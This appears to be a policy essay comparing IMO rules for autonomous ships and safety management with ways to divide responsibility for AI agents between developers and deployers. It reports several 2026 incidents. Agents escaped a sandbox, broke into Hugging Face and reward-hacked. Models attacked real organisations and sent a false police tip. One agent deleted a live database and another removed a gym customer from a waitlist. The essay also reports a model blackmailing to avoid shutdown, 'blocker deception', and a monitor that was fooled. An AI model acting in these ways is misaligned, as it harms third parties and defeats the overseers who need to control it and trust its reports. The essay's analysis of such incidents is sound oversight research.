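IMO has recently had to decide how the rule applies when software steers the ship. In May 2026 it adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, cargo ships that can carry out some functions without human intervention or under remote control. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, so that governments can try it out before agreeing on a binding version. Few such ships exist so far, although trials are becoming more common.

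IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) keeps the role of the Company and adds to its duties. The Company's safety management system should cover the autonomous functions and any remote operations centre, the place from which people run some or all of the ship. The Company should also document how it has divided tasks between itself, the ship and the centre. The code's definition of an "agent" includes people and software, so software may plan the route and avoid collisions, but it may not be the master.

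Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, no matter how much of the work software does. The master can be at a remote operations centre, but should be on the ship if anyone else is aboard. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment. Before taking over, a master should have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship and the centre.

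Much of the code deals with whether people could take control in practice. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the information the system gives them, check its decisions and override it. The override for navigation should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. If the ship can no longer operate within its planned limits, it should enter a "fallback state", a condition that its designers chose in advance and tested for safety. The system should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct its automated decisions.

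A refund agent could have a fallback state too. If its error rate rose or it lost its connection to the returns database, it could stop paying refunds, pass the requests to staff and keep answering simple questions.

Critics question the requirement for a human master. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* found that the draft code's demand for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of an autonomous ship. The draft acknowledged this tension but did not explain it. It is questionable whether a function can ever be completely autonomous in practice if someone must always be ready to take it over.

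That may be acceptable if the aim is safety and not autonomy for its own sake. A more practical worry is that the master will be responsible in name only. Da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this a "capability gap", in which a person has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act on it. This could easily happen with business agents. A retailer might appoint an employee to oversee an agent that decides 1,000 refund requests an hour. With 3.6 seconds for each request, the employee could not reasonably be held responsible for individual decisions, but could be held responsible for watching the total and stopping the agent if the total rose too fast.

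A developer that hosts a model is more like the code's remote operations centre than the shipbuilder, the owner or the crewing agency. The centre works from a distance, may serve several ships and can affect them while they are at sea. If a separate company runs the centre, that company can have its own safety management system and Document of Compliance, but its system supplements the Company's and does not replace it. The centre also needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and each ship's records list the centres that may operate it.

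A similar arrangement for AI would keep the retailer responsible for its agent, and would separately certify the developer for how it tests, updates and monitors its hosted models. That would put a check where a shared flaw would spread from. It would also require far fewer inspections. The autonomous ship code calls for extra surveys after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect a system's security or stability. If 1,000 retailers used a model that changed four times a year, inspecting the developer after each change would take four visits a year, compared with 4,000 to inspect every retailer.

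The parallel has limits, because a remote operator knows which ship it is steering. If a centre is approved to control one ship and wants to add a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. A developer may have thousands of customers and only a vague idea of what their agents do, so it couldn't obtain a certificate for each of them. The code is much less specific about companies that only write software. They should have ways of ensuring accountability, and investigators should be able to trace software back to them, but the code's certificates are for ships and remote operations centres. As da Luz points out, the code also does not settle who is liable for an accident.

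IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee decided that the code did not yet need separate provisions on how a master may delegate tasks. It agreed to a trial period, which it calls an experience-building phase, but its working group ran out of time to plan it and postponed the planning to the December 2026 session.

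Da Luz argues that the trial should examine handovers between remote centres, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the system under time pressure, as well as counting voyages without accidents. Near misses and failed interventions may be especially informative, because they show when the master can no longer use their authority.

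## Do agent failures start in the model or in the deployment?

Making one company answer for everything, as shipping does, works best if that company can prevent most of what goes wrong. Whether one company can do that for AI agents depends on where the failures come from. Faults from training are a reason to put safety duties on developers, and faults in an agent's access or supervision are a reason to put them on deployers.

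Five incidents or groups of incidents that came to light in 2026 give some evidence:

| Incident | Who set the goal | Who gave access | What the agent did unasked | Safeguard that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | OpenAI, but only to internal systems | Broke into another company to find test answers | A properly sealed test environment |
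| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Anthropic and a testing partner | The same two companies, by mistake | Attacked real organisations | No internet connection |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic | Anthropic | Invented a witness account | A block on submitting forms |
| Fitness class booking, August | A private user | The user, helped by a flaw in the gym's software | Removed another customer from a waitlist | User approval before changing anyone's booking |
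| PocketOS database, April | PocketOS | PocketOS, by leaving a key within reach | Deleted the company's live data | Keeping the key elsewhere |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them in a sandbox that should have kept them off the open internet. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages. They then searched for answers to the test, used login credentials that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed online, and copied four private collections of code.

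Nobody at OpenAI asked for this, but training had encouraged similar behaviour. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such shortcuts more likely. OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

OpenAI's supervision also failed. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package service, and they shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists repairs to the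 company's defences, including alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The test itself was part of the problem. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. The agents had been leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems, and those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up in their messages as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked on a task. A retailer can set an impossible task too, for instance by telling its agent to settle every refund request within five minutes while the returns database is down.

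### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but they did. An outside partner had built the exercises, and in its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

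Anthropic at first regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models had kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. It withdrew that view in September, after experiments in which its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence left no doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when they added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

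This difference matters for how duties are divided. None of the original instructions specified which systems were in bounds. Any deployer could write a clear rule about that, and it might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but stopping Mythos 5 would have required either better training or a barrier it could not cross. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises from the internet as planned would have prevented all four incidents, and also that the models behaved recklessly. These beliefs are compatible because the harm required both a reckless model and an open internet connection.

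On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on less serious cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the best known, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip went to spam and no detective followed it up, but the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to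 Philadelphia police* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Claude models had also filed visa forms during tests.

The instructions were careless. An agent told to perform tasks on random web pages will sooner or later fill in a form, and Anthropic could have blocked it from submitting forms in software. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring. But hardly any employee with the same instructions would have invented evidence in a murder case. A deployer can't write down everything a sensible person already knows not to do, so it has to rely on the developer to give the agent some of that judgement.

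In all these tests, the company that trained the model had also put it to work. OpenAI set the rewards in training and also decided not to stop the test in June, so no customer shared responsibility. The laboratory cases therefore show that both kinds of fault occur, but they provide very little evidence about how two separate companies should split the duties. The closest example is Anthropic's arrangement with its testing partner, where neither company made sure that the connection was closed. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested an Anthropic model that used fake identities to deceive real people. In that case the tester was separate from the developer, but a tester that lowers a model's safeguards on purpose is not much like a business, such as a shop, that deploys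 an agent.

### Two agents outside the laboratory

In the Australian fitness-class case, different people were responsible for each layer. A man named Andrew, who works for an AI company, wanted an assistant to book his morning workouts, so he used OpenClaw, free agent software that runs on its owner's device. The software developer Willison (2026) identified the model behind it as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Sharma (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system that let it reserve classes months ahead.

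Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. To test what it could do, the agent removed the person in first place, then reported that Andrew was now third. It could not put the other person back. The security writer Schneier (2026) remarked in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had long used this sort of story as a hypothetical in talks.

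ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that Andrew asked the agent to move him up the list. Any way of doing that would have put him ahead of people who had joined earlier, so some of the harm came from the request, although Sharma emphasises that he never asked the agent to remove anybody. The model came up with the idea of experimenting on a real customer's booking, and the agent software evidently didn't pause for Andrew's approval first. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions the case when discussing how several parties can share responsibility for an agent. Here the gym's software supplier would be one of them.

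PocketOS, the car rental software company whose coding agent deleted its live database, is a better example for ordinary businesses than Andrew, who was a private user. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would have cost PocketOS almost nothing, so it was probably the cheapest way to prevent the accident. Cursor, which supplied the agent, could have required approval before any deletion. Claude was trained to pause and ask, but that didn't prevent the accident.

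The PocketOS agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and an early version of the same model caused one of the four incidents in Anthropic's hacking exercises. In all three cases, the agent got round an obstacle by using access that nobody had meant it to use. Similar results in three different set-ups suggest a fault in the model. However, so many businesses use Claude that it would probably appear in any short list of accidents, and nobody has published how often Opus 4.6 met the same kind of obstacle and stopped.

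### Changing one layer at a time

Experiments can separate the causes better than accidents can, by changing the model or the set-up and keeping the other the same.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It ran the test first with the basic prompts that researchers use, then with the software and system prompt from its own products. In early results, the product set-up cut the attacks by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them, on records of the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

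Changing the model can also make a large difference. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the product safeguards. Its successor did so in 0% of cases, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the way it grades the model's work. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models still did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

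These results make it hard to assign each failure to one layer. Suppose a model goes out of bounds in 480 of 1,000 difficult tasks. A better set-up would reduce that to fewer than five, and a better model might reduce it to none. The deployer can then truthfully blame the model for all the failures, and the developer can truthfully blame the set-up for 99% of them, because either repair is enough by itself. A regulator would have to choose between the repairs on other grounds, such as which costs less and which is less likely to break.

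A fault in the model can disable a safeguard around it, which is one reason not to rely on a single repair. Anthropic tested several of its defences on its three main incidents. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the filters that check an agent's actions in its coding product would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

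Instructions also work better on some failures than on others. In simulated tests in 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. Telling the model not to do harmful things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it, The Decoder reported. Later changes to training worked better. Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward got perfect scores on the tests, with no blackmail, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip to the police, so a perfect score on one set of tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave on a web page the tests didn't cover.

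The measurement closest to an ordinary refund agent comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), which reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this failure "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced it. A refund agent with the same fault might fail to open a customer's order, decide the case anyway and never tell the staff.

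In this example the fault was in the model and the repair was in the set-up, but OpenAI was responsible for both. A business that uses Codex gets the extra instructions from OpenAI, but a retailer that builds its own refund agent on the same model would have to know about the problem and add similar instructions to its system prompt. The hundredfold improvement after the Hugging Face incident also came from OpenAI's own product set-up, and a small shop's own set-up could be much weaker. Safeguards outside the model therefore shouldn't all be the deployer's job. Developers make many of the best ones, so it might be sensible to require developers to offer them to all their customers and deployers to switch them on.

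### What incident reports leave out

AI companies choose much of what the public learns about their failures. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI published a long technical report later. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from asking the organisations whether they agree with the account.

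On the day of Anthropic's October report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stanciuc reported. But Ramakrishnan worries that plaintiffs may use a company's own safety research against it, and the same worry applies to incident reports. Johnson quotes a lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, who argues that after several such hacks no AI company can claim it didn't know its models were capable of them.

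A company may also not know what its models have done. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a hacking exercise. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

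It is hard to tell from these numbers how common such failures are. The first three incidents together involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the smaller search. All four involved seven runs in total, about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the larger search. The first figure is more relevant to an agent with internet access and instructions to attack something, but neither is much use to a retailer that deploys an agent.

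The public record most lacks reports from ordinary businesses. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, that company will probably notice and complain. But if a shop's agent wrongly refuses 50 refunds, the customers may assume they misread the policy, and the shop may never find out. Even the two cases from outside the laboratories involved people close to the industry: an employee of an AI company and a software business. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of agent failures that are dramatic hacks by powerful models and understates the share caused by a wrong setting or an inattentive reviewer.

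Outside investigators may correct some of this. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four hacking incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods. It also assessed the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Anthropic has published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check its change of mind. If a business kept equally good records of its agent's mistakes, someone could rerun the failed task with a different model, and then with tighter permissions, to see which change prevented the mistake.

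## Can a company answer for work and money it does not control?

A ship manager can have every safety duty for a ship while the owner sets the repair budget and an agency in another country picks the crew. A retailer that deploys an AI model it can't inspect or repair is in a similar position. The shipping industry has had this problem for decades, and IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2024) describes it in some detail.

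IMO's secretariat commissioned the study from four experts. Michelle Grech of the Australian Maritime Safety Authority led the panel, which also included a professor who had spent 13 years at sea, a sociologist who studies seafarers and a Swedish accident investigator. They asked 51 organisations for interviews, and 30 agreed. Ten were shipping companies, seven were flag states, and the rest included port inspectors, seafarers' representatives and consultants. Four recognized organizations answered the same questions in writing. The panel also used accident reports, audit results, port inspections and an online survey of 1,501 seafarers.

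The evidence on who controls what is mostly testimony. The panel couldn't check whether ships under hired managers have more accidents, because that required linking its data sets and the audit data generally lacked ships' identification numbers. It also reported how many kinds of organisation held a view rather than how many people did. There were only about six kinds, so "half of the groups" may mean three. Companies that manage safety badly seem unlikely to volunteer for an interview. The conclusions are the experts' own, and IMO's secretariat has not adopted them.

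### Managers without the budget

Half of the groups said the way companies organise themselves makes the Code less effective. Most said the Code does not suit today's companies, which have moved away from a single head office. Many now work from several countries, and some subcontract crewing, maintenance or internal audits.

One seafarer explained that the manager holds the Document of Compliance but the owner still controls the ship's budget, which affects whether stores and spare parts arrive on time. Only three of the 273 seafarers who suggested improvements to the Code raised this kind of problem, while 125 complained about how safety management works on board, often about paperwork. The low count may understate the problem, because the question was open-ended and a crew waiting for a part may not know who refused to pay for it.

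Subcontracting makes oversight harder. One flag state official had often seen companies fail to monitor their crew management effectively. A seafarers' representative described ships with crew from five agencies in five countries, whose quality nobody really controlled. Another flag state official said that when outside firms handle crewing and technical work, the manager may have no access to the files, making an audit of the Company very hard to complete. A port inspector said some companies hand over the responsibility along with the work, although the Code doesn't allow it.

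Other groups said that a company's structure makes no difference, because its senior management is responsible for applying the Code in any case. One group put the duty on the manager, regardless of its contract with the owner. It said that if the contract doesn't allow for safe operation, the manager should have negotiated a better one.

This view makes it clear whom to blame. But suppose a ship needs an $80,000 fire pump, the owner refuses to pay, and the manager earns $150,000 a year for running the ship. The manager can sail with the old pump, buy a new one and lose more than half of its fee, or give up the ship and lose all of it. The owner would have to pay if every manager refused to sail with the old pump, but it needs only one to accept. If one manager in ten would accept, an owner that asked ten would have about a 65% chance of finding one.

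### The panel's remedies

The panel's third recommendation would change the Code. It would state that a Company that delegates work keeps ultimate responsibility for all its duties. Subcontractors would have to give access to all their relevant systems and documents, and the Company would need a proper process for checking crewing agencies. If the Company is not the owner, the owner would have to provide enough resources to run the ship safely and might have to name a contact for the designated person ashore.

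The clause on ultimate responsibility would correct some companies' belief that they can subcontract it, but it would not get a manager the money for a pump. The duty on owners might. At present, the Code requires an owner that has hired a manager to do little more than report the manager's details to the flag state. Under the new duty, the two could still disagree about how much money is enough, but the manager could cite a rule.

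The panel also wanted to add a requirement to the Code for "management of change", a formal process for finding the risks in a change before making it. The panel considered this critical as ships take on new technology. It may be the most useful of the proposals for AI agents, because their models change far more often than ships do.

### Guidelines first

Norway proposed a comprehensive review of the Code in 2023, partly because of changes in how companies organise themselves. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee postponed the decision, and IMO (2024) still listed the proposal among the unfinished business for a later session.

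The committee took it up in June 2025, along with the study. It agreed to revise by 2028 the guidelines for governments and companies on applying the Code, but did not agree to change the Code itself. IMO's draft report of the meeting records "overwhelming support" for starting with the guidelines, and a view that members should avoid amending the Code "at this stage". *MSC 110* (2025), a summary by the American classification society ABS, gives the reason that the Code sets general goals and is flexible enough to cope with changes in the industry. One company had told the panel much the same thing because it feared that governments would use a revision to add detailed rules.

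The committee sent the third recommendation to the sub-committee revising the guidelines. This is an odd place for it, because guidelines can't require the owner to pay when the Code they explain contains no such duty. They can include an instruction for auditors to ask for a subcontractor's files, or a reminder that a Company stays responsible for delegated work.

The sub-committee started work in July 2026. *IMO III 12* (2026), by the classification society DNV, says that a working group will report to the next session and that draft changes should be ready for the one after. According to IRClass' *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments (III)* (2026), the aims include better oversight, support for digital safety systems and easier remote audits. Easier remote audits may conflict with the study's recommendation that auditors visit the ship except in exceptional circumstances.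 Remote access makes more sense for auditing a Company whose files are in four countries.

At the same session, the United States presented safety issues from its investigation of the Dali, the container ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments, 12th Session (III 12)* (2026), an account by the ship managers' trade association, shows that the old disagreement continued. Some delegations wanted to strengthen the Code with ideas from aviation, such as using data to find risks before an accident. Others replied that the Code already allows this and that companies need to apply it better. There was also concern about the cost to developing countries. The sub-committee left the matter for further work.

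The Maritime Safety Committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), but the draft guidelines won't be ready by then. More than two years after the study, an owner still has no duty under the Code to fund the safety of a ship that somebody else manages.

### What a deployer can find out about its model

A retailer that buys access to a model can usually find some information about how the developer tested it, such as OpenAI's warning about blocker deception in GPT-6.2. But the retailer has to find the warning and work out how it applies to refunds.

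Less has been published about finished agents. Of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, 25 had makers that disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. The Index relies mainly on public information, and a developer may share more in confidence with a bank that pays it millions of dollars, but probably not with a small shop.

Deployers can delay some updates. Developers often sell fixed versions of a model, called snapshots, and a retailer that asks for a particular snapshot can keep using it until the developer retires it. After that, the retailer has to switch, unless it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. If it bought a finished agent, the seller may decide when to switch models. The developer may also change the filters around a hosted model without changing the model's name.

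Developers should have to give customers enough notice of ordinary changes to test them, but should be free to make urgent security repairs at once and explain them afterwards. The six months that OpenAI gave users of its image model would be plenty of time for a shop to test a refund agent. Customers should not have a right to refuse updates forever, because the developer would have to keep each old model running for a few customers, and a retailer could keep using a model with a known security flaw.

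The retailer can partly protect itself against unannounced changes to its agent. Suppose it tests the agent every week on a fresh set of 200 old refund requests with known answers, and investigates if the agent gets six or more wrong. If the agent's normal error rate is 1%, the retailer will get a false alarm about one week in 60. If a change raises the error rate to 3%, the test has about a 55% chance of catching it in the first week and about a 91% chance within three weeks. The test costs little, but it only covers the kinds of request in the retailer's records.

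### Logs and incident reports

As with a ship and its subcontractors, no single company has all the records on an agent. The retailer has the returns records, and the developer has the model's inputs and outputs, if it keeps any. Some developers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before it acts, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the full text. A retailer investigating a strange refund might therefore lack the most useful record.

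European data protection law already deals with a similar problem. If a developer handles shoppers' personal data on a retailer's behalf, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the developer to tell the retailer about a data breach without undue delay. The developer must also give the retailer the information needed to show that the developer is complying, and allow audits. Large suppliers often offer an independent auditor's report because letting every customer inspect their offices would be impractical.

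These duties cover personal data, not the quality of the agent's decisions. If a model update makes an agent refuse valid refunds, whichever company discovers the fault first, the developer or the retailer, usually has to tell the other only if their contract requires it. The EU's coming rule on incident reports for high-risk systems won't normally change this for refunds.

A duty to report may not be enough if reporting is risky for whoever does it. Seafarers told IMO's panel that they hold back reports of accidents and near misses because they expect blame or punishment. AI developers that fear lawsuits have a similar reason to keep quiet. The panel wanted the Code to promote a "just culture", in which people can report problems without fear of punishment. A regulator of AI agents could treat promptly reported faults more leniently than concealed ones, without taking away an injured customer's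 right to compensation.

### Tracing an action to a company

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues, computer scientists in Liverpool and Abu Dhabi, propose recording the provenance of an agent's actions, meaning how each one came about, so that harmful actions could be traced to the companies behind them. They argue that checking each component separately is not enough, because an agent might use several add-ons, called skills, that each pass a safety review but break the rules in combination.

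Their records would have to show how much each company contributed to the harm and what steps led to it. They would have to show this while the agent is running, so that someone can stop it. A list made before launch would also identify every component and the company that develops, deploys or maintains it.

To measure a company's contribution, Hu and colleagues compare what happened with what would probably have happened without that company's decisions. If *p* is the company, ω the harm and τ the sequence of events, its causal contribution is:

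κ(*p*, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ without *p*'s decisions]

Suppose a refund agent pays out $10,000 overnight to people who are owed nothing. The developer had just updated the model, and the retailer had set no daily limit. Investigators rerun the night many times in a test environment, and the agent overpays by more than $1,000 in 90% of the runs. With the old model it overpays by that much in 10% of runs, and with a $1,000 daily limit it never does. The developer's contribution is the increase in risk from the update, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the retailer's is the increase from having no limit, 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

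A company is responsible only for harm that a reasonably informed company in its role should have foreseen. Unlike Colorado's new law, this rule would not let a developer avoid responsibility by failing to ask what its customers are building.

If the developer and the retailer both should have foreseen the overpayments, they share responsibility in the ratio 8 to 9. Any responsibility that doesn't fall on either company goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and didn't. The formulas don't determine the institutions' share, so someone has to choose it. For example, the developer and retailer could bear 47% and 53%, or they could bear 40% and 45% and leave 15% to the institutions, since both divisions fit the ratio.

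The measure also fails when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the retailer's prompt gives a returns period of 60 days instead of 30, and the model is so bad at dates that it would have accepted the late return anyway. If only one fault were corrected, the return would still be accepted, so each company's measured contribution is zero. Courts have special rules for this problem, and a provenance scheme would need them too.

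### What the records would require

Hu and colleagues regard their measure as an ideal that investigators can only approximate. They suggest approximating it with logs of the agent's steps and tool calls, records of its permissions, and reruns with one part changed or removed. For the refund agent, the retailer would need to save each version of its prompt, what the agent read, every call to the payment system, the limits in force and any human approvals. The developer would need to identify the exact model and filters that handled each request.

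The developer would also need to keep old models available for reruns. Otherwise, a retailer might discover a problem in January and find that the model behind it had been retired in December. The developer would only have to store the old model and run it for investigators, not keep selling it.

Reruns are slow because a model can act differently on each attempt, so many are needed. With 100 runs of the original events and 100 with one part changed, the estimate of a company's contribution could be off by about 0.14 either way. That is enough to tell 0.8 from 0.1, but not 0.8 from 0.9. Reruns would make sense for a $300,000 loss or a fault that affects thousands of shops, but for one $60 refund, the shop should just pay the customer.

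Even perfect records don't ensure that a company can pay for a loss. Hu and colleagues cite a review in which over 90% of the most popular skills on ClawHub, an online marketplace for agent add-ons, failed security checks. If one of these skills causes a loss, the records may show that its developer is a hobbyist with no money. This is a good reason to keep the deployer responsible for the add-ons it chooses.

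### Where the shipping remedies would fit

The closest match to a hired ship manager is a contractor that runs a shop's agent. Suppose the contractor is responsible for the shop's refunds, but the shop will pay for only one reviewer when the work needs three. The contractor then has a duty that depends on money the shop controls, as in the case of the owner and the pump. The panel's remedies apply almost unchanged. The shop should have to pay for adequate supervision, and the contractor should have to open its files.

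The panel also recommended that safety records stay on board for the life of the ship, even if a new Company takes over. When the shop changes contractors, the agent's logs and error reports should likewise pass to the new contractor, which would otherwise have to rediscover the old faults.

The same rules are harder to apply to a model developer. A shipowner can work out what one ship needs, but a developer can't sensibly fund the safety of every customer's agent, including agents it doesn't know about. It can pay to repair faults in its own model. A duty to provide "enough resources" would therefore mean enough to investigate reports, fix serious faults that affect multiple customers, and warn customers in the meantime.

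Trade secrets are an obstacle to opening some of the developer's files, but not all of them. A retailer has a strong claim to see records of its own agent's requests, and the developer loses little by providing them. Its claim to see training data or the details of an unrepaired security flaw is much weaker, because these could help a competitor or an attacker. An independent auditor could examine them and tell customers what they need to know, such as whether the flaw affects agents that read email. Customers would have to trust the auditor, but most shops couldn't make much sense of the raw files themselves.

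Answering questions from a large number of customers is less difficult than it first seems. If 100,000 business customers each asked a developer one question a month, and each answer took 15 minutes, the developer would need about 156 full-time staff. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $234 per customer a year. Most of the questions would be about the same few faults, so a public list of known problems could answer them for much less. The developer would still need staff for urgent reports, such as a shop's report that its agent is giving away money, because these can't wait for the list to be updated.

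## Do certificates and inspections find unsafe operators?

The ISM Code depends on auditors and port inspectors noticing when a Company manages safety badly. A similar scheme for AI would be worthwhile only if inspections found the careless businesses. Shipping has more than 25 years of results, but they are mixed, and some of the most striking figures are easy to misread.

### Faults that an auditor might have found

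IMO's 2024 study of the Code examined 65 accident investigations from 2010 onwards. Faults in safety management contributed to 53 of the accidents. The study also assessed whether an inspector could have found the fault beforehand. The answer was yes for 37 accidents and maybe or probably for another 13, together 77% of the 65.

In one case, the ship had an alarm that sounds if the officer on watch stops responding. The company's rules forbade leaving the key in the alarm, but the crew always left it there, so anyone could switch the alarm off. The officers still logged every day that the alarm was in use, which the investigators regarded as a "paper exercise". An inspector could have discovered the problem by checking where the key was.

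However, the panel drew its sample mostly from a search for reports that mention safety management, which helps explain why most of them cited it as a cause. The 53 cases don't show how often bad safety management causes accidents in general. The panel also didn't count ships that had the same faults but no accident.

The analysts also had the benefit of hindsight, since an accident investigator knows which procedure to look at. Herdzik (2026) writes in *Remarks on the Evaluation of the Correct Implementation of the ISM Code* that a shipowner has to maintain around a hundred procedures. If one is faulty and an auditor has time to check 20 at random, the auditor will miss the fault four times out of five.

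Still, many of the faults were basic. In 26 of the reports, people had not followed written procedures, and in 11 there was no written procedure. An auditor who stayed longer or watched the crew work would have had a reasonable chance of finding some of these faults.

### Audits that find very different amounts

The panel also collected audit results from 2019 to 2023. The share of audits that found at least one non-conformity was about 9% at one recognized organization and 45% to 50% at another. It was roughly 20% to 30% at the other three organizations with comparable data and at one flag state.

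The organization with the 9% rate may have unusually good clients. It may also have lenient auditors, or auditors who record small problems as "observations", which the panel left out of its figures. Someone could test these explanations by sending auditors from two organizations to the same ships and comparing their reports. If both found about the same number of problems, the clients would account for most of the difference.

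Even with consistent auditors, a non-conformity is weak evidence that a Company is unsafe. Suppose 10% of Companies are unsafe, and audits find a non-conformity at 60% of them and at 20% of the safe ones. Then 24% of all audits find a non-conformity, which is in line with most of the real figures. But only a quarter of the Companies with a non-conformity are unsafe, and about 5% of those with a clean audit are unsafe. The audit is useful for deciding where to look next, but a certificate based on it gives little assurance that a Company is safe.

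Auditors also find some kinds of problem much more easily than others. Maintenance made up almost a third of the non-conformities on ships, while the designated person ashore accounted for 0.2% and the master's authority for about 2%. Yet in the panel's survey, one seafarer called the designated person's job "relatively toothless", and others complained that commercial pressure overrides the master. An auditor can see a corroded valve, but a safety officer whom the directors ignore may have perfect paperwork. Similarly, an auditor of refund agents could easily test whether a spending limit works, but would find it much harder to learn whether the employee who can stop refunds would dare to do so on a busy day.

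### Port inspections in Asia and the Pacific

Twenty-two port authorities around the Pacific pool their inspection results under an agreement called the Tokyo MoU. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of ISM deficiencies (faults in safety management that port inspectors record) fell from 3,100 to 1,190 a year, while the share of affected ships that inspectors detained rose from 24.8% to 37.6%. The years in between help to explain these figures:

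| | 2013 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 31,018 | 31,372 | 22,732 | 24,894 | 30,887 |
| Inspections that found ISM deficiencies | 2,329 | 1,241 | 792 | 909 | 1,190 |
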